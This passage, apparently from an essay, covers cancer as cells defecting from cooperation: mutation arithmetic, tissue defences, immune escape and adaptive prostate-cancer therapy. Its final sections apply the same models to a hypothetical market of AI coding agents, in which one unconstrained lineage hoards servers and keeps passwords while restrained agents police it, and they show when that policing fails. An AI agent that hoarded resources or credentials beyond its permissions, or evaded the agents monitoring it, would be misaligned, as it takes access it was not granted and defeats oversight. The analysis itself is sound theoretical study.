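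Such small advantages can build a large tumour because they compound over many divisions. Let *T* be the time between divisions, *s* the advantage per driver, and *u* the chance that a division produces a new driver. The average wait between the first lasting lineage with *k* drivers and the first with *k* + 1 is about

(*T*/*ks*) ln(2*ks*/*u*)

The table uses *T* = 4 days, *s* = 0.4 percent and *u* = 0.000034.

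| Drivers in the clone | Growth per generation | Time to double | Wait for the next driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 23 months | 15 years |
| 2 | 0.8% | 11 months | 8.4 years |
| 3 | 1.2% | 8 months | 6 years |

A clone would therefore take about 29 years to go from one driver to four, and half of that time would pass before the second appeared. Individual cases vary widely by chance, even among the six patients that Bozic and colleagues simulated with identical parameters. In one, the second driver took 20 years to appear and the tumour was still microscopic. In another, it appeared within 5 years, and by 25 years the tumour weighed hundreds of grams.

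They also tested the estimate on people with an inherited condition that causes many polyps in the bowel. The model predicted that patients entering one trial would be 25 years old on average and have 35 polyps, and the actual patients averaged 24 years old and had 41 polyps. Halving the advantage raised the predicted age to 38, and doubling it lowered the age to 14. The model did worse on a second trial, in which young patients developed an average of 6.7 polyps over four years instead of the predicted 1.5.

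An earlier model by Beerenwinkel, Antal and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic progression and the waiting time to cancer*, needed a higher advantage, about 1 percent per mutation, to reproduce the genetic diversity of tumours. *An exactly solvable, spatial model of mutation accumulation in cancer* (2016) cites statistics suggesting that the first three driver mutations in some lung and colorectal cancers confer a much larger advantage than later ones. If so, an average of 0.4 percent would understate the advantage of the early mutations and overstate that of the later ones.

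### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Driver mutations are also common in people without cancer. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) sequenced 234 small samples of sun-exposed eyelid skin from four people. The skin worked normally, although between 18 and 32 percent of its cells carried mutations that selection had favoured. The team estimated that it had about 140 driver mutations per square centimetre.

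The oesophagus has fewer mutations than sun-exposed skin, but mutant clones cover more of it. *Mutations in normal tissues* reports that Martincorena and colleagues followed their skin study with 844 samples of healthy oesophagus from nine donors aged 20 to 75. In middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 percent of cells had mutations in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2 to 37 percent had mutations in *TP53*, a gene that normally helps to suppress tumours. Later studies have found clones with cancer-driver mutations in nearly all normal tissues, according to *Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin and Their Potential Implications* (2024).

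A clone can spread widely through normal tissue without being an early cancer. *Cancer as a disease of old age* (2020) reports that mutations that disable the *NOTCH1* gene affect more than half of the oesophagus lining in people over 50, but occur in only about 10 percent of oesophageal cancers. If these clones were the usual starting point of cancer, the mutations should be at least as common in tumours as in healthy tissue. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (2023) found that the mutations help clones spread through normal tissue but impair tumour growth.

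Whether a mutant lineage spreads also depends on the condition of the tissue. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes mouse experiments in which oesophageal cells that had lost *TP53* had an advantage after low-dose radiation but not in healthy young tissue. Neighbouring clones can also block each other's growth, and *Spatial constraints govern competition of mutant clones in human epidermis* (2017) attributes the outcome of competition in skin largely to limited space.

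Counting mutations is therefore a poor way to tell a harmless clone from a dangerous one. *Genetic Evolution of Melanoma* (2026) compared healthy skin, a mole and a melanoma (a cancer of pigment cells) from each of 14 patients, plus a mole and a melanoma from a fifteenth. The median number of mutations per million DNA letters was 70 in skin, 88 in moles and 134 in melanomas, but with so few patients the differences were not statistically significant. The affected genes differed more clearly. Moles often had a mutation in one of two growth-signalling genes, *BRAF* and *NRAS*, and many melanomas had further damage in genes such as *CDKN2A* and *PTEN*.

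Even a visible growth may never become dangerous. Ducasse and colleagues note that most people have precancerous patches or small contained tumours in organs such as the prostate, thyroid or breast, and that the body's defences usually keep them from becoming malignant.

### Cheats inside tumours

Once a clone has escaped the body's controls, its cells may come to depend on one another. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) review several examples in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. In one breast cancer experiment, one group of cells relied on a growth signal that another secreted, and the tumour reached full size only when both groups were present. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two cell types formed metastases together but not alone.

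This cooperation makes another invasion possible. If releasing a signal for new blood vessels reduces a cancer cell's growth by *k* and benefits its neighbours, the cells are playing the donation game, and assortment (*r*) determines whether a cell gains if it stops signalling. Daughter cells in a solid tumour usually stay close together, which raises *r* and protects the signallers. Where cells mix more freely, *r* falls and a non-signalling clone can spread.

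Capp and colleagues say that such a clone might even drive the cooperating cells extinct. They present this mainly as a theoretical possibility, and observe that many tumours grow large and well organised, so cooperation among cancer cells must often last. One reason may be that some of the help is a useful substance that cells release as a by-product of their normal activity. In that case *k* is zero, and a cell that stops releasing the substance gains nothing.

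Cancer cells can also reuse the genes that healthy cells use to cooperate. This would explain how cancer cells start cooperating so quickly, even though nearly every cancer dies with its host and the next one has to start again.

Aktipis and colleagues cite models in which tumour cells that take more than their share of resources deplete their surroundings. Selection then favours cells that can move elsewhere, so competition within a tumour may encourage invasion and spread. A cell that cheats others in the tumour therefore doesn't necessarily help the patient.

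### Whether "cheating" is the right word

Aktipis and colleagues' definition of a cheating cell requires a fitness advantage, but nobody had measured one in most of the growths they surveyed. They inferred cheating on labour from disorganised tissue, for instance, and cheating on resources from unusually large cells, but such features can have other causes. Later researchers dismissed one reported tumour in a sea cucumber as an odd outgrowth of the gut, and the crests that form on some cacti may result from injury or viruses. The case for cheating is much stronger in human tumours, where researchers have estimated the fitness advantage.

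Biologists also disagree about where cancer begins. Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein argue that it begins with a disturbance of the tissue, not with a mutant cell. In their tissue organisation field theory, cells divide by default, and cancer develops when the interactions that normally keep a tissue in order break down. If they are right, selection among mutant cells is a poor explanation of the disease.

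The surveys of healthy tissue give this view some support, since they show that cells can carry cancer mutations for decades without forming a tumour. The multistage arithmetic is also consistent with it, because Armitage and Doll required only that the changes be distinct and stable, and deliberately did not assume they were mutations.

Selection still acts among cells. *Targeting notch signaling pathway in esophageal cancer* (2026) reports that researchers found 2,055 mutations in the coding part of *NOTCH1* in healthy oesophagus tissue from nine people, and that 98 percent of them altered the protein. If the mutations had spread by chance alone, roughly a quarter should have left the protein unchanged. This is strong evidence that selection spreads mutant clones, but not that such clones are enough to cause cancer.

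The two accounts are compatible if a clone's advantage depends on the surrounding tissue, as it did in the irradiated mice. Tissue damage could then turn a disadvantage into an advantage without any new mutation. Aktipis and colleagues accept that cancer depends on both cheats and surroundings that fail to suppress them. Ducasse and colleagues argue that cheats do best where a disturbance has weakened controls and resources are plentiful.

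Researchers still disagree about whether a disturbance can cause cancer without a heritable change in any cell. One test is to remove the disturbance and see whether the growth continues. Bacteria cause tumour-like galls in plants, and the altered cells seem able to keep multiplying after the bacteria have gone, which suggests that the cells pass on a lasting change. But in red algae, a normal plant can often regrow from a disorganised mass of cells, so those cells had probably not lost their ability to cooperate. Neither case closely resembles human cancer, but they show that disorganised growth can occur with or without a lasting change in the cells.

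## How the body suppresses defecting cells

A mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours usually fails to start a cancer. The body may kill it, stop it from dividing, crowd it out or confine its descendants to a small patch of tissue. These defences either lower the clone's advantage, *S*(*x*), or limit the share it can reach.

### Checks inside the cell

Proteins inside each cell monitor its DNA and the signals that make it divide. If they detect damage or abnormal signals to divide, they can pause division for repairs, stop it permanently (senescence) or trigger programmed cell death. A dead or senescent cell leaves no descendants. Aktipis and colleagues note that the checks on division overlap, so losing one doesn't necessarily let the cell divide unchecked.

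The gene *TP53* is central to this defence. Its protein, p53, builds up in damaged cells and switches on genes that carry out all three responses.

Killing damaged cells or making them senescent uses up cells. Other cells must divide to replace the dead ones, and senescent cells stay in the tissue, where they release inflammatory signals that can help nearby tumours grow. Mice engineered to have permanently overactive p53 developed few tumours but aged early. Mice with an extra copy of the p53 gene under normal control also resisted tumours, and they aged normally. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from responding when there is little damage.

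The defence fails when a mutation disables *TP53*, because all the cell's descendants inherit the loss. About half of human cancers have a mutation in this gene.

Large animals have more cells in which such mutations can occur. An elephant has roughly 70 times as many cells as a person, so by Armitage and Doll's formula it should develop cancer at about 70 times the human rate at any given age. Yet Aktipis and colleagues report that elephants and whales get less cancer than their numbers of cells and cell divisions predict. This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Some recent surveys have found more cancer in larger species, but the increase is far less than proportional to size.

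Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, where humans have one. When researchers irradiated white blood cells from both species, about twice as many elephant cells as human cells destroyed themselves. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still debate how many work. The experiment also doesn't show that the extra copies explain elephants' low cancer rate. Other animals have different protections. Aktipis and colleagues cite more than 380 post-mortems of naked mole rats that found no malignant tumours, although vets have since reported a few cases.

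An elephant could offset the added cancer risk from its size with a modest improvement. If cancer requires seven changes, reducing the rate of each to about 55 percent of the human rate would cancel out a seventyfold increase in cells, since 0.545⁷ is about 1/70.

### Competition from neighbouring cells

Cells can also displace less fit neighbours that would have survived on their own, a process known as cell competition. In *Precancer*, Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021) tested whether cell competition removes early tumours from the mouse oesophagus. For eight weeks, they gave mice a carcinogen found in tobacco smoke, which produced mutant clones in otherwise normal tissue and microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells. They counted the tumours in different groups of mice over the next 18 months.

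| Time after the carcinogen | Mice | Tumours | Tumours per mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 | 588 | 147 |
| 1 month | 5 | 408 | 82 |
| 3 months | 3 | 73 | 24 |
| 6 months | 5 | 92 | 18 |
| 12 months | 4 | 58 | 15 |
| 18 months | 6 | 42 | 7 |

About 90 percent of the tumours had disappeared within a year. The team found no dying cells in the 23 early tumours they checked for cell death, and the tumour cells were dividing normally. Mice without a working immune system lost tumours just as quickly.

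To test competition directly, the researchers switched on a gene that made scattered cells of the normal lining spread faster. More tumours disappeared, and the loss closely tracked the area that the new clones covered. In another group of mice, a drug gave the whole lining a similar advantage, so mutant clones no longer had an edge over tumours, and fewer tumours disappeared. Changing competition in opposite directions had opposite effects, which is much stronger evidence that competition removes tumours than the counts alone.

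A faster-growing resident can therefore turn a tumour's advantage into a disadvantage without any change in the tumour itself.

The drawback is that the lining fills with mutant cells. *Cell competition* describes mice in which one type of mutant clone replaced the entire lining of the oesophagus. A year later the mice were healthy and had no tumours there, although the cells in the lowest layer were 30 percent more crowded. A more dangerous clone can also spread this way. In *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis*, cells with a *p53* mutation took over most of an otherwise normal mouse oesophagus within a year. When they had to compete with many other mutant clones, they covered only 5.5 percent of it.

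Cell competition fails against a tumour that competes as well as its neighbours do. More than 98 percent of the tumours that Colom and colleagues sequenced after a year had mutations in *Notch1*, *Atp2a2* or both. *Notch1* mutations also give clones in the normal lining their strongest advantage. According to *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* (2024), many tumours may have mutations that mainly hide the weakness that would otherwise lead neighbours to displace them.

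A tumour can also survive because it changes the tissue beneath it. Skrupskelyte, Rojo Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Precancerous niche remodelling dictates nascent tumour persistence*, studied the same kind of mouse tumour. Ten days after the carcinogen, about a third of the tumours had a scaffold of fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue. After eight months 82 percent did, because the number of tumours with a scaffold had stayed roughly constant while most of the others had disappeared. Those proportions imply that about 60 percent of the tumours were lost, a smaller share than in the 2021 counts, so the strength of this defence is uncertain.

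Skrupskelyte and colleagues also placed healthy lining cells on connective tissue from early tumours. The cells took on a tumour-like shape and multiplied rapidly, although they had never been exposed to the carcinogen. This supports Soto and Sonnenschein's claim that disturbed tissue can make normal cells grow abnormally. In the mice, though, the scaffold formed in response to stressed tumour cells, so the mutant cells still contributed to the growth.

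Nobody has yet shown that neighbouring clones remove tumours in people. *NOTCH1* mutations are relatively scarce in human oesophageal cancers, which fits the idea, but these mutations also impair tumour growth, which could explain their scarcity without any competition between clones.

### The immune system

Cells display fragments of their own proteins on surface molecules called HLA. If a mutation produces an unfamiliar fragment, an immune cell called a T cell may recognise it and kill the mutated cell. Other immune cells, called natural killer cells, attack cells that display too little HLA. A tumour cell that loses its HLA is therefore harder for T cells to recognise but more vulnerable to natural killer cells.

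Immunologists divide the immune response to a tumour into three phases. In elimination, immune cells destroy the whole tumour, usually before a doctor could find it. In equilibrium, they kill tumour cells about as fast as new ones appear, so the tumour survives but does not grow. In escape, variants that immune cells can't recognise or attack outgrow the others, and the tumour expands. The immune attack helps cause escape by giving those variants an advantage over other tumour cells.

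Evidence for equilibrium comes from mice that had received a carcinogen months earlier but had no growing tumours. When researchers suppressed their immune systems, many of the mice developed tumours. Similarly, two people developed melanoma from the kidneys of a donor whose own melanoma had apparently been cured 16 years earlier. The drugs they took to prevent rejection also weakened their immune response to the donor's cancer cells.

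The main drawback of immune suppression is damage to healthy tissue. T cells that attack normal protein fragments cause autoimmune disease. The body limits this risk by destroying many such cells as they mature, including some that might have recognised a tumour. Aktipis and colleagues add that tumours often benefit from the inflammation that immune cells cause.

According to Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, tumours can escape the immune system by reducing their HLA or by producing large amounts of surface proteins that switch off T cells. Both mouse oesophagus studies found that early tumours survived equally often with and without a working immune system, so immune cells probably play little part at that stage in that tissue.

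### Small compartments

The layout of a tissue can limit a clone that no other defence has stopped. The lining of the bowel consists of millions of tiny pits called crypts, and a few stem cells at the bottom of each crypt produce the rest of its cells. These other cells move up the crypt, specialise and fall off within days. A mutation in one of them is usually lost with the cell, whatever advantage it would have given.

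Suppose a crypt has six stem cells and one acquires a 5 percent advantage. By the Moran formula, its descendants take over the crypt with a probability of 18.8 percent, compared with 4.8 percent in a large, undivided population. But a stem cell with a 5 percent disadvantage still has a 14.6 percent chance of taking over. Fitness therefore has little effect on which clone takes over a small compartment, and any one clone can take over locally more easily.

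Crypts protect the body because a mutant clone that takes one over gains so few stem cells. At the rate used earlier, 0.000034 new driver mutations per division, a clone of six stem cells would take about 4,900 cell generations on average to acquire its second driver, or 54 years at four days per generation. A clone that had spread through six million stem cells would acquire about 200 new drivers in every generation. The protection isn't complete, because among millions of crypts some will acquire a second driver much sooner than average.

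The oesophagus has no crypts. Colom and colleagues describe its dividing cells as a single continuous layer, in which a clone spreads sideways until it meets others of similar fitness. Neighbouring clones therefore help limit its spread, as crypt walls do in the bowel.

A tissue that depends on a few stem cells is vulnerable if they die, and it may have to relax its boundaries to repair a wound. A mutant crypt can also spread its cells by splitting in two more often than its neighbours do. The membrane beneath the lining helps to keep cells in place. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (2025) adds this to the five earlier kinds of cooperation between cells.

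### Starting again from one cell

Even a clone that takes over a tissue normally passes nothing to the next generation. In mammals, eggs and sperm come from the germ line, a group of cells that separates from the rest of the body early in development, so mutations in the skin or bowel don't reach it. Each offspring also begins as a single fertilised egg, so it doesn't inherit a mixture of competing cell lineages.

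Unlike the other defences, starting each generation from one cell doesn't depend on detecting anything. It gives each clone only one lifetime to build on its advantage. It also keeps relatedness within the body close to 1, a benefit that unrelated parties lack when they police one another. However, each generation has to rebuild the whole body and loses any useful changes that arose in its parents' tissues.

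Mutations in the germ line bypass this defence. People who inherit a faulty copy of *TP53* have a weakened check in every cell and a very high lifetime risk of cancer. Clones can also compete inside the testis. Some mutations in the gene *FGFR2* help sperm-producing stem cells spread, so the share of a man's sperm that carries them grows as he ages. Children who inherit one of these mutations have Apert syndrome, a rare disorder of the skull, hands and feet.

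A cancer can also spread to another host without passing through an egg or sperm. Aktipis and colleagues report that a blood cancer affected up to 95 percent of softshell clams in some populations. Biologists have since found that its cells pass from one clam to another.

### Why independent defences multiply

Suppose three defences each miss 1 percent of defecting cells. If they fail independently, a cell has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) of getting past all three.

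Now suppose that a single fault disables all three defences in one cell in a thousand. Each defence could still miss 1 percent of cells overall, because the shared fault would account for only a tenth of its misses. But about one cell in a thousand would get past all three, a thousand times as many as before. A fourth defence with the same weakness would hardly help. Testing each defence separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still have a 1 percent failure rate.

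Cell-cycle pausing, senescence and cell death are separate responses, but losing *TP53* can weaken all three together, so they aren't independent defences.

The multiplication also assumes that a clone doesn't grow between one defence and the next. Suppose that a cell passes the first defence and has 1,000 descendants before they meet the second. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. For a clone of six cells, that chance is about 6 percent. By limiting the size of clones, small compartments therefore also make the other defences more effective.

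### How the defences wear out

Salzet describes cancer as a gradual loss of enforcement, in which each new fault makes it a little easier for a cell to defect and still prosper. Mutations disable the checks inside cells, and damage to DNA repair then makes further mutations more likely. Chronic inflammation, scarring and ageing disrupt the structure of tissues, and tumour cells evade immune attack.

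In early growths, the body still corrects some of these failures. Later, clones change their surroundings in ways that help them survive, and in advanced cancer they cross tissue boundaries. Salzet says this framework organises known mechanisms and is not a formal model, so it does not estimate how much each defence contributes or how quickly it declines.

A gradual decline can produce a sudden change, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a mutation adds 5 percent to a clone's growth per cell generation, and three defences each subtract 2 percent.

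| Strength of each defence | Total subtracted | *S* | Average cells per founder, over all generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6.0% | −1.0% | 100 |
| 90 percent | 5.4% | −0.4% | 250 |
| 80 percent | 4.8% | +0.2% | No limit |

After the defences lose the first 10 percent of their strength, the clone still dies out, but on average it produces two and a half times as many cells before it does, and any of them could acquire another mutation. After the next 10 percent loss, the clone can grow without limit. A doctor who counted only growing tumours would see no change until the defences had lost a sixth of their strength. Small clones that persist for longer would be an earlier sign.

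Age also changes the cells that a new tumour competes with. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2026) reports that clones favoured by selection occupy less than 10 percent of the oesophagus lining in people in their twenties, but as much as 80 percent in people over 60. Some of those clones may displace early tumours, so the older lining isn't necessarily less well defended.

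### When treatment helps resistant cells

Cancer drugs can remove competitors that were holding back a more dangerous clone. A tumour may have many cells that a drug can kill and a few that resist it, with the two types competing for space and nutrients. High doses kill nearly all the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones then grow with little competition. Ecologists call this competitive release.

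Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, modelled this process with equations that ecologists use for competing species. In a version with two cell types, resistant cells grow at the following fraction of their maximum rate:

1 − (*R* + *αQ*)/*K*

*R* is the number of resistant cells, *Q* is the number of sensitive cells, and *K* is the number of cells the tumour can support. The competition coefficient *α* measures how strongly an additional sensitive cell holds back the resistant population, compared with an additional resistant cell.

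Let *K* be 10,000, *R* be 100 and *α* be 1.1. With 9,000 sensitive cells, the resistant cells don't grow. If treatment reduces the sensitive cells to 1,000, the resistant cells grow at 88 percent of their maximum rate. If the doctor stops treatment when 4,500 sensitive cells remain, the resistant cells grow at about 50 percent of their maximum rate, and their growth slows as the sensitive cells recover.

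Adaptive therapy aims to control a cancer for longer, without trying to cure it. The doctor gives a drug until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, then pauses treatment so that cells sensitive to the drug can grow back and compete with the resistant ones.

The strategy works best if resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones when there is no drug. *Adaptive cancer therapy* (2025) attributes this slower growth to the energy spent on the machinery of resistance. For abiraterone, the prostate cancer drug in the main trial, researchers have not directly measured this difference in growth. Zhang and colleagues infer it because sensitive cells are more common before treatment. Resistant cells could also be rare because they arose recently, so the inference is weak.

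### The prostate cancer trials

The trial began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. It enrolled men with metastatic prostate cancer that had kept growing after treatment lowered their testosterone. The men took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that tumours can use to make their own testosterone. Doctors stopped the drug when a man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size, had fallen by more than half. They restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

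The first report, in 2017, covered 11 men, who had received an average of 47 percent of the standard dose. Scans showed that the cancer had progressed in one of them, compared with 14 of 16 men on continuous treatment at the same hospital.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, reported longer-term results for 17 men on adaptive therapy and 16 on continuous treatment. With adaptive therapy, the median time before the cancer progressed was 33.5 months and median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 14.3 and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. All 16 men on continuous treatment had died, while seven of the 17 on adaptive therapy were still alive, including four whose cancer had not progressed after more than four years.

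These are large differences, but the researchers did not assign men to the two treatments at random. In *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, Mistry (2021) pointed out that the first report gave no information on several factors that predict how well patients do on abiraterone. The adaptive group might have lived longer without progression because its members were healthier at the start. The report also compared them with 546 men from an earlier trial who had joined before taking the drug, whereas the adaptive group included only men whose PSA had already fallen by more than half on abiraterone. Mistry concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive therapy was better, and that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial had tested adaptive therapy.

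In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) accepted much of this. They called their comparison groups "imperfect controls" and acknowledged that selection bias could explain the advantage over the larger group. They showed that the two groups at Moffitt had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread. But the hospital had not routinely measured the continuous-treatment group's lactate dehydrogenase, one of the predictors Mistry named.

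The reports also differ on where that group came from. According to the first, some of the men received treatment before the trial opened and others declined to join, but according to the later ones, the men chose standard treatment. Either way, the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways, and with so few patients, a handful of unusually healthy men could account for much of the gap.

A much larger randomised trial had already tested pauses in a different hormone treatment, at an earlier stage of the disease. *The Optimal Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer with Oligometastatic Disease* (2026) reports that among 1,535 men, median survival was 5.1 years with pauses and 5.8 years without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trial began with eight months of continuous treatment, which killed too many of the sensitive cells for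 the pauses to work. Their simulations fit this explanation but support it only modestly, because the team already knew the trial's result when they ran them.

The Moffitt group had planned its own randomised trial, but standard care changed when doctors began giving abiraterone earlier in the disease. *ANZadapt*, a randomised trial led by the Australian and New Zealand research group ANZUP, compares adaptive with continuous treatment using abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. ClinicalTrialsFinder lists 168 participants and a start date of November 2022, and ANZUP describes the trial as in follow-up.

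## When separate lineages can suppress an invader

A body cell that destroys itself to stop a tumour protects close relatives that carry nearly all the same genes. Competing AI lineages aren't related in this way. If some of the five restrained coding lines spend money on catching the sixth, all five benefit when it shrinks, including any that spent nothing. Policing, which means any action by members of a population that lowers the fitness of defectors, will therefore last among separate lineages only if the policer gains something the others don't or if somebody compels the lineages to do it.

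### A market that polices itself

Suppose that restrained agents check server logs, report kept passwords and refuse to share servers with hoarders. Before any policing, the unconstrained lineage has a constant advantage of *s* per period. Policing lowers its growth by *p* times the share of policers in the market, because more policers catch more hoarders. Each policer loses *e* times the invader's share, since confrontations take time and hoarders may retaliate. If every restrained agent polices, the share of policers is 1 − *x*, and the invasion advantage is

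*S*(*x*) = *s* − *p*(1 − *x*) + *ex*

A rare invader meets almost nobody but policers, so it fails if *p* is greater than *s*. As it spreads, fewer policers remain and each has more to do. The advantage reaches zero at the threshold share

*x*\* = (*p* − *s*)/(*p* + *e*)

With *s* = 0.05, *p* = 0.20 and *e* = 0.10, the threshold is 50 percent. It would be 75 percent if policing put the policers at no disadvantage, and 25 percent if policing were half as effective.

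| Invader's share | *S* without policing | *S* with policing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| 40 percent | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 60 percent | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| 80 percent | +0.05 | +0.09 |

When the invader's share is 60 percent, policing slows the takeover but can't stop it. Above two thirds, policing speeds up the takeover because the policers lose more growth than they take from the invader, so the restrained lineages would do better to stop policing.

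### The time available for detection

Policers can't act against a lineage until they recognise it, and until then it grows at its full advantage of 0.05. A lineage that starts at 0.1 percent of the market reaches 1 percent after 46 periods and 10 percent after 94. It reaches the 50 percent threshold after about 138 periods, which is how long policers have to detect it.

Policing also works much faster when it starts early. If it begins when the lineage holds 10 percent, it pushes the lineage back to 0.1 percent in about 33 periods. If it begins at 40 percent, this takes 58 periods. Waiting another eight periods at that point would let the lineage reach the threshold, after which policing alone could no longer reverse the invasion.

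A stronger invader shortens the window because it grows faster and has a lower threshold to reach. Raising its advantage from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the threshold to a third of the market and cuts the window from 138 periods to 62. If the advantage stays at 0.05 but a developer launches the lineage at 1 percent of the market, the window is 92 periods. There is no window if the developer launches it above the threshold.

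### When watching costs something

So far we have assumed that every restrained lineage polices. Some might keep to the constraints themselves but leave the policing to others, which would make them second-order free riders. They harm no one, and they may be slightly cheaper for customers.

Suppose that checking logs lowers a policer's growth by 1 percentage point per period, whether or not there is anything to find. In a market with no hoarders, the free riders then outgrow the policers by 0.01 per period. If policers begin with 99 percent of the market, they fall to half after about 460 periods and to 25 percent after about 570. A rare invader's advantage over the free riders is 0.05 minus 0.20 times the policers' share, so the invader can enter once that share falls below 25 percent.

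An observer who counted hoarders would see none in any of the 570 periods, and might conclude that the defence was working or that nobody needed it. Policing also becomes less able to stop large groups of invaders well before it fails against rare ones. If we include what agents give up to keep watch and compare the invader with the average restrained agent, the threshold is 47 percent when every restrained agent polices and 30 percent when only half do.

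In Maynard Smith and Price's model, Mice could become common in a population of Retaliators only by chance. Here, free riders have an advantage over defenders, so selection removes the defenders.

An invasion doesn't bring policing back in this model. When hoarders arrive, policers spend resources on confrontations as well as on watching, while free riders do neither and get the same protection. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the general problem. If punishers personally gain more from punishing than they lose by it, punishment can increase at first, but only to a modest frequency. Otherwise, punishers supply a public good that cooperators who never punish can exploit.

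*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) describes an asymmetry that makes the problem smaller. A cooperator makes a sacrifice every time, but a punisher makes one only when there is a defector to punish. Once defectors are rare, punishers are at almost no disadvantage, so a small benefit to groups that contain them can be enough to keep them. In the coding market this applies to *ex*, which shrinks to zero as the hoarders disappear, but not to the 1 percent cost of watching. Reducing that cost would therefore help a great deal. At 0.1 percent, the decline from 99 to 25 percent would take about 5,700 periods.

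### Frank's model of mutual policing

Policing can pay for itself if the policer's own group was suffering badly enough. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how early replicators, the molecules that first copied themselves, could form cooperative groups without parasites ruining them. His review of the subject, *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003), gives the fitness of a group member as

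*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*)[*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*][1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

In this equation, *a* is the member's investment in policing, *z* is how hard it competes for a larger share of the group's resources, and a bar marks the group average. The parameters *c* and *d* set how much policing and competing, respectively, reduce the member's vigour. The first factor is the vigour the member has left after both reductions. The second is its share of the resources, of which a fraction *ā* is divided equally through policing and the rest is left to competition. The third is the group's productivity, which falls as the competition that policing doesn't prevent increases.

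Let *r* be the member's relatedness to its group, counting itself as part of the group. Six unrelated members of equal size therefore have an *r* of 1/6. If there is no policing and competing costs nothing (*d* = 0), selection raises *z* until it equals 1 − *r*, and the group's productivity falls to *r*. Now let one member begin to police a little. For each unit of policing it loses *c* times its current fitness, or *cr*. It raises the group's average policing by *r* units, and each of those restores 1 − *r* in productivity. Policing therefore spreads from zero when *r*(1 − *r*) exceeds *cr*, or

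*r* < 1 − *c*

Policing thus spreads more easily among unrelated members than among relatives, the reverse of what Hamilton's rule implies for self-restraint. Close relatives already hold back, so policing has little left to restore. Unrelated members compete until the group is nearly ruined, so each has very little to lose by putting part of what remains into policing. Six unrelated lineages would end up with a sixth of their possible productivity, and policing would then spread at any cost *c* below 5/6.

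That is less reassuring for a market whose members are still restrained. If the average *z* is only 0.05, perhaps because the developers trained their agents that way, the same calculation gives a different condition:

*c* < *rz̄*/(1 − *z̄*)

For six unrelated lineages, the cost of vigilance must now be below about 0.9 percent. Frank's model explains how policing could arise after unrestrained competition has caused damage, but members in the model have little reason to be vigilant beforehand.

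Frank also warns about removing policing. When competing uses few resources, policing can increase *z*, because members put more effort into evading it. He compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts it at the surface. A population that had evolved under strict policing could do more damage after the policing stopped than one that had never been policed.

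### Punishing those who don't punish

The most direct remedy for second-order free riding is to punish the free riders too. Suppose policers refuse to deal with restrained agents that don't police, which costs a free rider 0.05 times the policers' share. Policers then outgrow free riders whenever they hold more than 20 percent of the market, provided the refusals cost them nothing. If refusing does cost something, a policer could save money by penalising hoarders but not free riders, and would then be free riding on the policers that penalise both.

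Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed "moralistic" strategies that close this gap by punishing anyone who fails to punish, whatever the original offence. When such a strategy is common, nobody gains by dropping any part of it. The behaviour it enforces need not benefit anyone, which is why the title includes "or anything else".

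The policing equation includes the gain from breaking a rule, *s*, and the penalty, *p*, but no term for what the rule achieves. If hoarding were the norm and agents penalised any lineage that gave servers back, a lineage that could gain 0.05 by giving them back would fail just as the hoarder did. A rule's stability therefore shows only that the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it, and the rule may still be worthless or harmful.

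*The Evolution of Norms* raises the related puzzle of why A should punish B for what B did to C. It argues that groups need such third-party punishment to keep their behaviour stable. That is a good reason for a group to want it, but a member can still gain by leaving the punishment to others.

### Punishing together

A lone punisher bears all the losses from a fight, which makes it hard for punishment to begin. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who act only when enough others will join them. Groups have 18 members and last 25 rounds on average. Before the first round, each punisher signals that it is willing to punish, which lowers its own payoff. If at least *τ* other members have signalled, the punishers cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise, they don't punish, and they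 defect like everyone else.

Punishers also lose less when more of them act together. Each of *n* punishers loses *k*/*n*², so a lone punisher loses *k*, while four lose *k*/16 each, or *k*/4 in total. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles reason that a heavily outnumbered target can do little harm to any of its attackers.

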